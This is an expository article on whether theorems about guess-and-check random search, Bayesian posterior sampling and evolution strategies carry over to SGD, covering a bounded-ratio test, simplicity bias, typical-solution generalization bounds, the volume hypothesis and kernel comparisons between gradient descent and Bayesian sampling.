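# What theory built on simple optimizers like random search tells us about SGD

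## The learners compared and what it takes for a result to carry over

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard procedure for training neural networks, but it is hard to analyse. Much of the theory of how networks learn therefore concerns simpler procedures, such as drawing networks at random until one fits the data, idealized Bayesian inference, or simulated evolution. Whether a theorem about one of these also holds for SGD depends on how differently the two procedures behave and on what the theorem is about.

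A neural network uses a long list of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Changing the weights changes the function the network computes. Training starts with a set of examples, each an input paired with its correct output, and adjusts the weights to make the loss small. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. In classification, the training error is the share of these examples that the network gets wrong, and the test error is the share it gets wrong among new examples not used in training. A network with low test error is said to generalize.

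Modern networks usually have more weights than training examples, so many different settings of the weights can fit the same training data. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 images for training and 100 for testing. There are 2^100 ways to label the test images odd or even, about 1.3 × 10^30, and a network of this size can produce any of them while making no mistakes on the training images. Zero training error alone is therefore no reason to expect good answers on the test set. Yet the networks that SGD produced got only 1.88% of the test images wrong on average.

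Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning procedure end at one fitting solution (a weight setting with zero training error, or with loss below some threshold) rather than another. Part of it is architectural bias, which is present in randomly drawn networks of a given design before any training. The rest is implicit bias, which the optimizer adds without anyone specifying it. Suppose 99% of the random networks that fit the training data classify a smudged digit as odd, and SGD-trained networks do so at the same rate. The architecture is enough to explain that result. If those random networks split evenly but SGD-trained networks always answered "odd", the optimizer would be responsible. Researchers still dispute how much each part contributes to generalization. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes implicit bias as the prevailing explanation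 and the volume hypothesis, which credits the architecture, as its rival.

### Four learners

Guess and check is the purest form of random search. It draws every weight in a network from a fixed probability distribution, such as the Gaussian that practitioners use to set starting weights, and computes the training error. If the error is zero, it returns that network; otherwise it discards all the weights and draws again. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that stops once the training loss falls below a chosen threshold. In both versions, a failed draw has no influence on the next one, however close it came to succeeding.

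The Bayesian learner starts from the same distribution and reweights every weight setting by how well it fits the data. In the simplest case, it gives zero probability to settings that don't fit and rescales the rest so the total is one. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) uses a softer version, which multiplies the starting density by exp(−L), where L is the loss. This learner is an idealization, since it weighs all settings at once. It can either average predictions over the reweighted distribution or draw a single network from it. The single draw is the fair comparison with SGD, which also produces a single network.

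Evolutionary methods randomly mutate a network's weights and score the results, but they differ in how they use the scores. The genetic algorithm in *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) uses them for selection. It scores a population of about a thousand networks and keeps the best few as parents. Each new network is a copy of a randomly chosen parent with Gaussian noise added to its weights, except for one, which is an unaltered copy of the current best network.

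An evolution strategy (ES) averages instead. It holds one central weight vector μ, tries N random perturbations v_i of size σ around it, and scores each perturbed network with a fitness function F. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, write the update, with step size α, as

μ ← μ + (α / Nσ) × Σ v_i F(μ + σv_i).

The centre moves toward perturbations that scored well. The sum estimates the slope of a smoothed version of the fitness, so Such and colleagues class ES as a gradient method and reserve "gradient-free" for their genetic algorithm. Sarkar and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of objectives, the ES update converges to the ordinary gradient as the number of weights grows, provided σ shrinks fast enough. Although ES and the genetic algorithm are both called "evolution", a theorem about one need not apply to the other, and ES is much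 closer to SGD. ES is also in current use. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) compares language models fine-tuned by ES with others trained by reinforcement learning.

SGD starts from randomly drawn weights θ. It picks a small batch of B examples out of n, computes the gradient of the loss on that batch (the direction of steepest increase), moves the weights a small step η in the opposite direction, and repeats with a new batch. The batch gradient equals the gradient on all the data plus some noise. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives the covariance of that noise as roughly (n − B)/(nB) × C(θ), where C(θ) measures how much the gradients of single examples differ at the current weights. When B = n, the noise vanishes and the method becomes full-batch gradient descent. Variants such as Adam rescale the step separately for each weight.

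So the end point of SGD depends on its starting point, its path, and settings like η and B. Guess and check has no counterpart to any of these. The Bayesian learner looks closer, at least in theory. According to *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026), a common step-by-step method for sampling from the Bayesian distribution is identical to plain SGD except that its noise is independent and Gaussian, whereas the structure of SGD's noise comes from the batches.

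Theorists like random search because its candidates do not depend on the data. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) use this property in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*. The whole sequence of random networks could be written down before looking at any training example. If a fraction p of random networks computes the target function exactly, the search will stop after something like 1/p draws at most, so it amounts to choosing from a list of about 1/p functions fixed in advance. Textbook results for finite lists then show that roughly log(1/p)/ε training examples are enough for a test error below ε. This argument does not carry over to SGD, because every network it passes through depends on the data and so cannot be listed in advance.

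The Bayesian learner is also easier to analyze, because its outcome is given by a formula that doesn't depend on a training path. ES updates are averages over Gaussian noise, which remain well defined even where the score jumps. SGD is much harder to analyze. Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025) observe in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* that most analyses of implicit bias cover only linear models or two-layer networks, because it is difficult to determine which solution the optimizer will reach on a non-convex loss, which can have many separate valleys.

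### Prior, posterior and the chance that SGD ends at a function

It is better to compare these learners by the functions they learn than by their weights, because many weight settings compute the same function. Mingard and colleagues define three probabilities.

The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that randomly drawn weights make the network compute f. Adding up P(f) over all functions that fit the training set S gives P(S), the chance that a random network fits. The posterior is the prior restricted to those functions and rescaled:

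P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise.

P_SGD(f|S) is the probability that SGD, started from random weights and run until it makes no training errors, ends at f. Mingard and colleagues describe it as a measure of the size of f's basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which training leads to f. In their experiments, a "function" is a labelling of the test images, so the number of possible functions is finite.

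Guess and check returns exactly one draw from the posterior, so any theorem about a single posterior draw also applies to random search. For the search to return f on draw t, the first t − 1 draws must all fail to fit the data, which has probability (1 − P(S))^(t−1), and draw t must compute f, which has probability P(f). Summing over all t gives a geometric series whose total is P(f)/P(S), which is P_B(f|S). For example, if ten of a million random networks fit the data and eight of those ten compute f, Bayes' rule gives f a probability of 0.8. Guess and check returns f with the same probability, because it is equally likely to stop at any of the ten.

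### The bounded-ratio test

Suppose there is a number C such that

P_SGD(f|S) ≤ C × P_B(f|S) for every function f.

For any set of functions, such as all those with test error above 10%, let e be the probability that guess and check returns a member of the set. Summing the inequality over the members shows that SGD returns one with probability at most C × e. For example, if e = 10^-6 and C = 1000, that probability is at most 10^-3.

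The bound is useful only when e is well below 1/C. With the same C and e = 0.01, the bound is 10, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. So results about what random search almost always does can carry over to SGD, but results about what it does half the time usually can't. The inequality is also one-sided. It can hold even if SGD avoids functions that random search often returns, but it may fail if SGD returns some functions far more often than random search does.

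The logarithm of the smallest workable C is the Rényi divergence of order infinity, which van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, define for finite sets as the log of the largest ratio between two distributions. C can equal 1 only if the distributions are identical, because both add up to one. Training would then sample from the Bayesian posterior, which Scherlis and Belrose judge likely false for real networks. But a C of 10 or 1000 would still be enough to transfer a strong theorem. Buzaglo and colleagues similarly argue, without using C, that when badly generalizing solutions are a tiny share of the solutions that fit the data, an algorithm can generalize badly only by giving that share a significant probability.

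SGD has to be compared with the posterior, which is the distribution of random networks that fit the training data. Conditioning on an event of probability P(S) can multiply the probability of an outcome by as much as 1/P(S), as a worked example in van Erven and Harremoës shows. Here P(S) is the probability that a random network fits the training set, and for a realistic training set 1/P(S) is enormous. A trait found in one random network in a million may be present in every random network that fits the data. Observations of untrained networks are therefore weak evidence about trained ones unless we account for this factor.

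If SGD reaches even one function to which the posterior gives probability zero, the ratio is infinite, so no finite C exists and the test yields nothing. Yoshida and colleagues' theorem about random fitting solutions makes a milder assumption, that the sampling distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to the uniform one. This means that any set with probability zero under uniform sampling also has probability zero under the sampling distribution. The assumption is enough for their theorem because they show that the bad solutions have probability exactly zero, but it would not be enough if those solutions were merely rare. An optimizer that always stopped at the fitting solution with the smallest weights would violate even this assumption, because a single point has probability zero under the uniform distribution.

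A finite C can also be too large to be useful. Alexander and colleagues study matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network, and prove that as the layers grow wider, guess and check ends up generalizing no better than a single random draw made without looking at the data. Earlier results had shown that gradient descent generalizes well in such models. If gradient descent nearly always generalizes well and a random draw does so with probability p, then C must be at least about 1/p. The ratio is large here because gradient descent generalizes better, but a large ratio prevents theorems from carrying over whether SGD favours a good outcome or a bad one.

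Experiments can put a lower bound on C, but an upper bound is much harder to establish. Mingard and colleagues ran SGD a million times on the digit task and drew a million samples from an approximation to the posterior. The two samples had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior draws. A later section discusses what this close agreement implies about generalization. The other 2.30% of SGD runs, about 23,000, ended at functions that did not appear in the posterior sample. The standard Good-Turing estimate, which uses the share of outcomes seen exactly once, puts the posterior's total probability for all such unseen functions at 0.13% or less. So C is at least about 17 on this task, unless the discrepancy comes from the approximation to the posterior.

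A factor of 17 would be harmless, but the data give no upper limit on the ratio of a function's probability under SGD to its posterior probability. A function that SGD finds once in a hundred million runs will probably be missing from a sample of a million. Its posterior probability might be 10^-9, or it might be 10^-30, which is roughly the average over all the labellings that fit. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that direct sampling cannot reach the improbable functions and that a full comparison is not feasible. They also count two networks as the same function if they agree on the 100 test images, whatever they do on other inputs. Van Erven and Harremoës show that grouping outcomes like this can lower the largest ratio but never raise it. These limitations matter little for average accuracy, which the common functions determine, but they matter a great deal for an argument that some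 particular kind of network is too rare for training ever to find.

### Function, cost and proxy

The bounded-ratio test covers claims about which function a learner ends up with. These include claims about the function's test error and its complexity. They also include claims about how many training examples are needed for good generalization, because that number describes how the returned function improves with more data.

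C has no bearing on claims about how long the search takes. Two learners could return the same functions with the same probabilities while one took minutes and the other took billions of years. Guess and check needs about 1/P(S) draws on average. Peleg and Hein's *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) notes, as a baseline, that a function chosen at random fits n two-way labels with probability 1/2^n, which for 32 examples is about one in four billion. Pakman and colleagues report that those experiments stopped at 32 training examples and that going further would take a prohibitive amount of computation. In the digit task, SGD fitted 10,000 images in each of a million runs. A proof that random search needs exponentially many attempts is therefore no evidence that the same problem is hard for SGD.

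Other claims concern how far a learner can optimize a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what somebody wants, such as the training loss, before the proxy becomes misleading. Random search is comparatively safe here, again because a ratio is bounded. If a learner draws n networks and keeps the one with the best score, it is at most n times as likely to end up with any given network as it would be from a single draw. A hidden fault present in one random network in a billion therefore has at most a one in a thousand chance of appearing in the best of a million, however high the faulty networks score.

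Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in *New paper* (2015), turns this into a design principle. It ranks the available actions by a proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q of some trusted distribution, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under that distribution. If the hidden harm from an action is never negative, the expected harm also rises by a factor of at most 1/q.

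SGD has no such cap. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that a random draw would match the behaviour of one small trained language model, Pythia 31M, with probability around 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8). That estimate covers only that network and its near neighbours, so the chance of drawing some network with an equally low loss must be higher. Even so, no feasible number of random draws comes near what an ordinary training run reaches. Random search is a fairer model of SGD when the two are compared at equal training loss, because both have then pushed the proxy equally far and the bounded-ratio test applies. At an equal number of evaluations, random search has barely moved the score, so its good behaviour doesn't show what SGD will do with the same budget.

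## What has been proved about random search

Guess and check generalizes well whenever a random network has a reasonable chance of computing the right function. The proof takes a few lines. Much of the later theory of random search consists of showing that this chance is large enough.

### The basic guarantee

Let p be the probability that a single random draw computes the target function, meaning the function that produced the training labels. A network that computes the target makes no training errors, so the search never continues past one. The chance that the first T draws all miss the target is (1 − p)^T, which is at most exp(−pT). Choosing

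T = (1/p) × ln(2/δ)

brings that chance down to δ/2. The search therefore stops within T draws with probability at least 1 − δ/2.

It may stop early, at a network that fits the training data but computes some other function. Call a network bad if its test error is above ε. A bad network gets one random example right with probability less than 1 − ε, so it gets all n training examples right with probability less than (1 − ε)^n, which is at most exp(−εn). The chance that at least one of the T networks is bad and still fits the training set is no more than the sum of the individual chances, T × exp(−εn). Mathematicians call this step a union bound. The sum is at most δ/2 once

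n ≥ [ln(1/p) + ln ln(2/δ) + ln(2/δ)] / ε.

With that many examples, the search returns a network with test error at most ε, except with probability δ. Buzaglo and colleagues prove this bound with a tiny extra term from rounding T up to a whole number.

Suppose p = 2^-20, and we want a test error below 10% with 98% confidence, so ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.02. The three terms in the bracket are 13.9, 1.5 and 4.6. They add up to 20, so about 200 training examples are enough. The search needs about a million draws on average to hit the target, and with 99% probability it stops within five million. If p falls to 2^-40, the number of examples rises only to about 340, but the expected number of draws rises to about a trillion.

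The factor (1 − ε)^n is correct only for guesses made without looking at the data, so the proof does not cover SGD. The same calculation fails for a learner that stores the training set in a lookup table and answers yes or no at random for every other input. This learner produces one candidate, so T = 1, and the calculation would imply 90% accuracy from about 46 examples. But the table is certain to fit the training examples because the learner built it from them, and it is right only half the time on new inputs. The proof therefore can't show that SGD learns better than a lookup table, although it may be far better.

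A bound that holds for every learner must account for all the functions the network could compute. If each of M weights can take Q values, there are at most Q^M such functions, and the textbook bound requires n ≥ [M ln Q + ln(1/δ)] / ε. For a million 16-bit weights and the same ε and δ, that is about 110 million examples, compared with 200 for guess and check.

The bounded-ratio test is less wasteful. Suppose SGD is never more than C = 1000 times as likely as guess and check to return a given function. Then SGD fails at most 2% of the time if guess and check fails at most 0.002% of the time. The formula gives about 280 examples for that, only 80 more than guess and check itself needs for a 2% failure rate. But the calculation assumes that C stays at 1000 for every training set of that size, and the theorems about random search don't give a value for C.

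### Why random networks favour simple functions

The guarantee would be useless if every function were equally likely. Seven yes-or-no variables have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 functions that give a yes or no for each combination. With p = 2^-128, the formula gives about 950 examples, but the function has only 128 possible inputs.

However, random weights do not make every function equally likely. Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, distinguishes choosing a function at random from constructing one at random. Buzaglo and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary programming language in which a program is a string of bits and the computer ignores everything after the first END marker. If we draw a million bits at random, a program that takes 20 bits, including its END marker, appears with probability at least 2^-20, because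 the other bits can take any value. Longer programs leave fewer bits free, so each one is less likely. If we instead draw uniformly from programs without the ignored bits, short programs lose this advantage.

Neural networks contain similar padding. When all the outgoing weights of a unit are zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the function. Many weight settings therefore compute the same simple function, while a complicated function may need precise values for nearly all the weights. Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis analysed this many-to-one map from weights to functions in 2019. Pakman and colleagues recount their evidence that the probability of random weights producing a function falls roughly exponentially with the length of the function's shortest description. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias.

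Even if an outcome's probability falls exponentially with its complexity, a simple outcome is not necessarily likely. *A brief note on simplicity bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that complex outcomes are exponentially more numerous, so together they may still be more likely than simple ones. There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K, and the bias toward simplicity has to be strong enough to offset that growth. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) concludes that in standard networks the bias offsets it exactly.

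Their evidence comes from networks with seven yes-or-no inputs. In the 2023 preprint of the study, these networks have ten layers of tanh units, which apply an S-shaped function to their input. The researchers drew the weights from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, and measured a function's complexity by how well an algorithm could compress its list of answers to the 128 possible inputs. At σ = 1, random networks were about equally likely to compute functions of any level of complexity, even though the vast majority of functions are complex. At σ = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but most random networks computed complex ones.

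Both kinds of network were then trained with a variant of SGD on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested on the rest. On simple targets, the σ = 8 networks made far more errors. On very complex targets, both kinds did poorly. A learner that chose uniformly among the 2^64 functions that fit the training data did no better than chance. The comparison suggests that SGD cannot make up for a poor prior, at least on this task. It doesn't completely isolate the effect of the prior, because σ also determines SGD's starting weights and therefore its path.

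Simplicity bias also depends on a network's components. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) drew random weights for many designs, computed the outputs over a grid of inputs, and measured how fast the outputs varied and how well they compressed. Networks of ReLU units, which replace negative inputs with zero and pass positive ones through unchanged, almost always computed simple functions, whatever the network's depth or the size of its weights. With tanh or sine units, complexity rose steeply with both depth and weight size. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside each layer, removed the effect of weight size. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low at any depth. Multiplying signals, as attention layers do, raised complexity.

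Teney and colleagues also built a network whose architecture was not biased toward either slowly or rapidly varying functions. With random weights, it computed functions that looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but the trained network was practically useless. In this case, any implicit bias in gradient descent did not make up for the lack of bias in the architecture.

So p may be large for a simple target in one architecture and negligible in another. This is hard to reconcile with Berchenko's claim that simplicity bias is universal and nearly unavoidable. Berchenko's theorem for deep networks covers only networks of width w whose weights have a standard deviation below 1/(s√w), where s is the slope of the activation function at zero. In such a network, signals that start near zero shrink toward zero from layer to layer, until the output hardly depends on the input.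 The theorem does not cover larger weights, the range in which Teney and colleagues saw tanh networks become complex.

### Theorems about typical solutions

Typical solutions are the fitting solutions that guess and check returns with high probability. Theorems about them usually start with a lower limit on p. Berchenko takes this limit from earlier work on Boolean formulas, which are trees of AND and OR gates whose leaves are input variables or their negations. If the smallest tree for the target has L gates and there are v variables, a large random tree computes the target with probability at least ¼ × (1/8v)^L. The union bound then shows that random search over trees beats chance on new inputs when L is small compared with n / log v. The theorem assumes noise-free labels and becomes exact only as v grows.

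Berchenko applies this result to a million black-and-white 784-pixel images and concludes that random search avoids overfitting for targets of up to roughly 350,000 gates. That figure leaves out the constants in the inequality, and including them reduces the limit to about 12,000 gates for 90% accuracy. This is still a rich class of functions, but a random search for a target of that size would never finish in practice.

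Buzaglo and colleagues find a lower limit on p for neural networks. They assume that a "teacher" network produced the labels without noise, and that the network being trained, the "student", has the same depth as the teacher but more units per layer. Every weight takes one of Q values, including zero, and guess and check draws each weight uniformly from them. The activation function must output zero when its input is zero.

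A student with one hidden layer and no bias terms computes the teacher's function if some of its hidden units copy the teacher's units and all the others have an outgoing weight of zero. The incoming weights of those other units can take any value. With d inputs, k hidden units in the teacher and h in the student, only dk + h weights need specific values, so p is at least Q^−(dk + h). For 100 inputs, 5 teacher units, 1,000 student units and Q = 4, dk + h is 1,500, and the basic guarantee gives about 21,000 examples for 90% accuracy. The student has 101,000 weights, and the bound that counts all its functions would require 1.4 million examples.

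In deeper networks, the student's width raises the bound considerably more, unless each unit has a scale factor that can switch it off. With scale factors, the number of examples needed depends mainly on the teacher's size and grows only in proportion to the student's width. Buzaglo and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed ε, among networks that fit the training data, the share that generalize badly shrinks exponentially as the training set grows, and the bounded-ratio test requires a share this small.

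The weak point of this result is that it relies on a small teacher, which may not exist. For ResNet50, an image classifier with a test error of about 25% on the ImageNet photo collection, the bound would match that error if a teacher with about 159,000 weights produced the labels. Buzaglo and colleagues cannot check whether such a teacher exists, since standard training may fail to find it even if it does. They also extend the result to continuous weights in two-layer networks, but must also assume that no training example lies too close to a boundary where one of the teacher's units or its final answer switches. On generic Gaussian data, the distance to the nearest boundary was close to the limits of numerical precision, so the continuous bound is no better than the quantized one.

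Real labels contain mistakes, and one response is to stop the search before it fits them. Buzaglo and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds if the search allows a small training error, but the number of examples needed then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, study what happens when the search must fit every label, including the wrong ones.

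Suppose each label is flipped independently with probability r. Harel and colleagues prove that the expected error of a typical solution, measured on new labels that are just as noisy, approaches 2r(1 − r) as the training set grows. For r = 10%, that is an error of 18%, compared with 10% for the teacher. Against clean labels, the typical solution is wrong about 10% of the time. Fitting the noise therefore causes errors on clean labels that remain as the training set grows, but their rate is proportional to the noise. The field calls this tempered overfitting, as opposed to benign overfitting, where the harm from fitting noise vanishes, and catastrophic overfitting, where the network ends up near chance.

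The proof splits the student into a part that copies the teacher, a part that memorizes the flipped labels, and two layers that combine them. Memorizing the flips takes about H(r) bits per training example, where H is the binary entropy, or 0.47 bits when r = 10%. So the chance that a random network fits the data falls roughly as 2^(−0.47n), and the search needs about 2^(0.47n) draws. A network with error ε fits all n examples with probability (1 − ε)^n. The union bound multiplies this probability by the number of draws, so it is useful only for errors above 1 − 2^(−0.47), or 28%, however large n becomes. Harel and colleagues prove the same 28% limit with an information-theoretic argument that allows the noise to depend on the input, whereas the 18% figure requires independent noise.

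Their assumptions are restrictive. Weights and unit outputs must be zero or one, and the network must have at least 16 layers. The hidden layers that copy the teacher must be wider than the teacher's by more than about n^(3/4) units, but the total number of units must be small compared with n. Repeated inputs must also be rare, because two copies of an input with different labels would make a perfect fit impossible.

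Yoshida and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion by geometry. They consider regression, where each output is a real number, and prove that the test error of a random fitting solution becomes exactly zero at a finite number of examples. Let D be the number of weights in the student, and D* the dimension of the set of weight settings that reproduce the teacher exactly. The error is zero with probability one once

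n ≥ D − D* + 1.

Each example is an equation that the weights must satisfy, and each new equation removes one dimension from the set of wrong solutions that still fit. After enough examples, that set has a lower dimension than the set of correct solutions, like a curve next to a surface. A random point among the solutions that fit is then wrong with probability zero.

For a teacher with 5 hidden units and a student with 1,000, both with 100 inputs, the bound is 1,507 examples, even though the student has about 102,000 weights, including biases. The bound for the yes-or-no version of the problem is much higher, at 21,000 examples, partly because a yes or a no carries much less information than an exact real number. The theorem requires noise-free outputs and a student that can reproduce the teacher exactly. It also requires inputs drawn from a continuous distribution and smooth activation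 functions such as tanh, so it doesn't cover ReLU.

The remaining condition is absolute continuity. Yoshida and colleagues sampled by guess and check rather than SGD in their main experiment because SGD may favour particular sub-regions of the fitting set and so break this condition. Such a preference does not invalidate the exact theorem if the probability remains spread over a positive volume.

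When the outputs are real numbers, no search reaches a loss of exactly zero in practice, so Yoshida and colleagues also prove a version for weights within a small distance of the fitting set. It guarantees a small error for most of that neighbourhood under uniform sampling. Even a preference for a sub-region could matter here, because SGD might favour the small part that the guarantee doesn't cover.

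In the experiment, guess and check collected 1,000 networks with training loss below 0.01 at each training-set size, for linear networks of two, four and six layers. The test losses agreed with the bound. Random search was too slow for LeNet, a small image classifier, so Yoshida and colleagues used the gradient-based optimizer Adam instead. A check with pattern search, which uses no gradients, gave largely the same results. The LeNet experiment is some evidence that the conclusion extends to a gradient method, but the theorem does not imply this.

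### The volume hypothesis

These theorems are special cases of a broader conjecture. Alexander and colleagues define the volume of a set of weight settings as its posterior probability, that is, the chance that random weights belong to the set given that they fit the training data. The volume hypothesis states that the settings that generalize well have a much greater volume than those that do not. For a chosen error level ε,

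P(test error ≤ ε | weights fit) ≫ P(test error > ε | weights fit).

Guess and check returns one draw from the posterior, so the hypothesis means that guess and check usually generalizes well. Whether this is true can depend on the prior, the architecture and the data. For example, Alexander and colleagues prove that in matrix factorization, guess and check generalizes worse as width increases and better as depth increases.

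The theorems on typical solutions are about the sizes of the regions, and a learner could still end up in a small one. They therefore don't support the further claim, made in many discussions, that SGD generalizes because it is more likely to land in the larger regions.

Pakman and colleagues object that the hypothesis explains little even when it is true. They regard it as a consequence of simplicity bias and call volume, as a foundational explanation, "either tautological or ill-defined". It is ill-defined, they argue, because a training set alone does not determine which solutions generalize. If two targets agree on every training input and disagree on all others, the posterior is identical for both, but any solution that generalizes well for one generalizes terribly for the other, so the hypothesis cannot hold for both. If the target is specified, the explanation is nearly tautological,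 since it amounts to the claim that a random solution generalizes well because most solutions do.

The objection is sound in that the hypothesis does not explain why the large regions should contain the right functions. But the hypothesis is still a testable claim about a given architecture and task. Simplicity bias provides the missing explanation, because it can be measured before anyone chooses a target.

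*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) observes that explanations based on simplicity bias presuppose that simpler solutions are better. Teney and colleagues found tasks where they are not, such as arithmetic with remainders, on which unusual architectures that favour complex functions can generalize better than standard ones. The theorems on typical solutions assume that the bias matches the task, by taking the target to be a short formula or a narrow teacher. They prove that random search succeeds when the target is simple for the architecture in use, but they don't show how many real tasks have such targets.

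## When gradient descent samples like a Bayesian learner

Gradient descent can return exactly what guess and check returns, a single draw from the posterior. This happens in linear regression with more weights than training examples and noise-free labels, when the starting weights are drawn from the prior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (2020) attributes the result to Matthews and colleagues (2017). The method is called sample-then-optimize because it draws the weights at random, then runs gradient descent until they fit the training data.

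### Two weights and one equation

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, which start as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Fitting the only training example requires 2a + b = y. The weights that satisfy this equation form a line in the (a, b) plane. The direction (1, −2) runs along the line, and (2, 1) is perpendicular to it.

The prior is equally wide in every direction, so the components of the weights along (2, 1) and (1, −2) are independent, each with variance 1. The training example fixes the component along (2, 1) but gives no information about the one along (1, −2), which therefore still has mean 0 and variance 1 in the posterior.

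The loss ½(2a + b − y)² has the gradient (2a + b − y) × (2, 1), so every step of gradient descent is parallel to (2, 1). If y = 5 and the weights start at (1, 1), they end at (1.8, 1.4), and a − 2b equals −1 at both points. Training moves each starting point perpendicularly onto the line 2a + b = y, so the component along the line keeps its original distribution. The resulting distribution is the posterior, so C = 1 in the bounded-ratio test.

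The same argument works for any number of weights. It also covers SGD, because the gradient of each example points along that example's input, so small batches can't move the weights in a direction that the data don't constrain. If the labels contain noise, an exact draw from the posterior also requires adding fresh random noise to every label and penalizing movement away from the starting weights, neither of which ordinary training does. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) describes both additions.

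The match no longer holds for sign descent, a simplified version of Adam. Sign descent uses only the sign of the gradient, so it moves every weight by the same amount. In the example, it moves along (1, 1). Starting from (1, 1), it reaches (5/3, 5/3), which also fits but has a different value of a − 2b. Over all starting points, the component along (1, −2)/√5 has mean −y/(3√5) and variance 10/9 after training.

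These numbers look close to 0 and 1, but no finite C exists, because the ratio of a wider normal density to a narrower one grows without limit in the tails. With y = 0, sign descent is about twice as likely as a posterior sample to land four standard deviations from the centre, and about 140 times as likely to land ten standard deviations away. The mismatch therefore matters mainly for claims about very rare outcomes.

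The scale of the starting weights also affects which posterior gradient descent samples. If they have standard deviation s instead of 1, it samples the posterior for that narrower prior. As s shrinks to zero, every run's endpoint approaches (2y/5, y/5), the fitting solution with the smallest weights. The density at that point is 1/s times what it is under the posterior for the original prior. With k free directions the factor is (1/s)^k, so for s = 0.1 and a thousand free directions it is 10^1000. A theorem about guess and check at one weight scale is therefore of little use for predicting gradient descent from a much smaller start, even in a linear model.

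### Infinitely wide networks

The output of a very wide network is nearly linear in its weights. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) shows that, as the layers widen, gradient descent on a network behaves like gradient descent on its first-order Taylor expansion around the starting weights. However, the exact match between gradient descent and Bayesian sampling does not carry over to these networks.

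In the infinite-width limit, a random network is a Gaussian process, which means its outputs on any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. The kernel K(x, x′) gives the covariance between the outputs at x and x′. Conditioning this process on the training data gives the Bayesian answer, which Mingard and colleagues use to approximate the posterior.

Gradient descent depends on a second kernel, the neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′). It is the inner product of two gradients, those of the output at x and at x′ with respect to all the weights, and it determines how far a training step on x′ moves the output at x. He and colleagues give the end point of training with squared error as

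f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X)),

where f₀ is the random network before training, X the training inputs and Y their labels. A posterior draw obeys the same formula with K in place of Θ. Both learners start from a random function and correct it where it misses the data, but they spread the correction to other inputs differently.

For example, suppose there is one training input and one test input. Let K be 1 for each input with itself and 0.5 between them, and let Θ be 2 for each input with itself and 0.6 between them. The Bayesian learner applies half of the training input's correction to the test input, while gradient descent applies 0.6/2, or 30%. If the training label is +1, the output at the test input has mean 0.5 and variance 0.75 under the posterior, and mean 0.3 and variance 0.79 after gradient descent. The output is therefore negative 28% of the time under the posterior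 and 37% of the time after gradient descent, a ratio of 1.3. If a hundred test inputs behaved this way independently, these small ratios would multiply, and gradient descent would be more than 10^11 times as likely as the posterior to make all hundred outputs negative.

Bobby He and colleagues trace the difference to the layers below the last. The last layer contributes exactly K, the covariance of the random starting function, to the tangent kernel Θ, and the earlier layers contribute the rest, Θ − K. Training all the layers changes the function according to Θ, but the starting function has only covariance K, so the trained networks do not sample any posterior unless the two kernels are multiples of each other. Training only the last layer makes the kernels equal and restores the match, but leaves the earlier layers random. They propose adding a fixed random function with the missing covariance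 to each network before training all the layers. In the infinite-width limit, each trained network is then an exact posterior draw, but for a prior with kernel Θ, whereas guess and check over the network's weights uses a prior with kernel K.

Both kernels also stay fixed, however much data the network sees. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) points out that a fixed tangent kernel cannot describe feature learning, in which a network's internal representations change during training. K has the same limitation, but it comes from the infinite-width limit rather than from the Bayesian comparison. At finite width, the posterior can also favour weights with useful features, and *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) builds its theory on such a posterior. So whether or not the two limits agree, SGD and guess and check could learn the same features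 or different ones in a practical network.

### Gradient noise as a sampler

In the linear example, the trained models differ only because their starting weights differ. SGD also has noise from its randomly chosen batches, which could in principle make it sample the posterior regardless of its starting weights.

The model for this idea is Langevin dynamics, which adds independent Gaussian noise ξ to each step of full-batch gradient descent:

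θ ← θ − η∇L(θ) + √(2ηT) ξ.

With small steps and enough time, the probability of finding the weights at θ becomes proportional to exp(−L(θ)/T), where T is a temperature. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, acts as a Gaussian prior. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* derives the prior's variance as T/γ, where γ is the strength of the decay.

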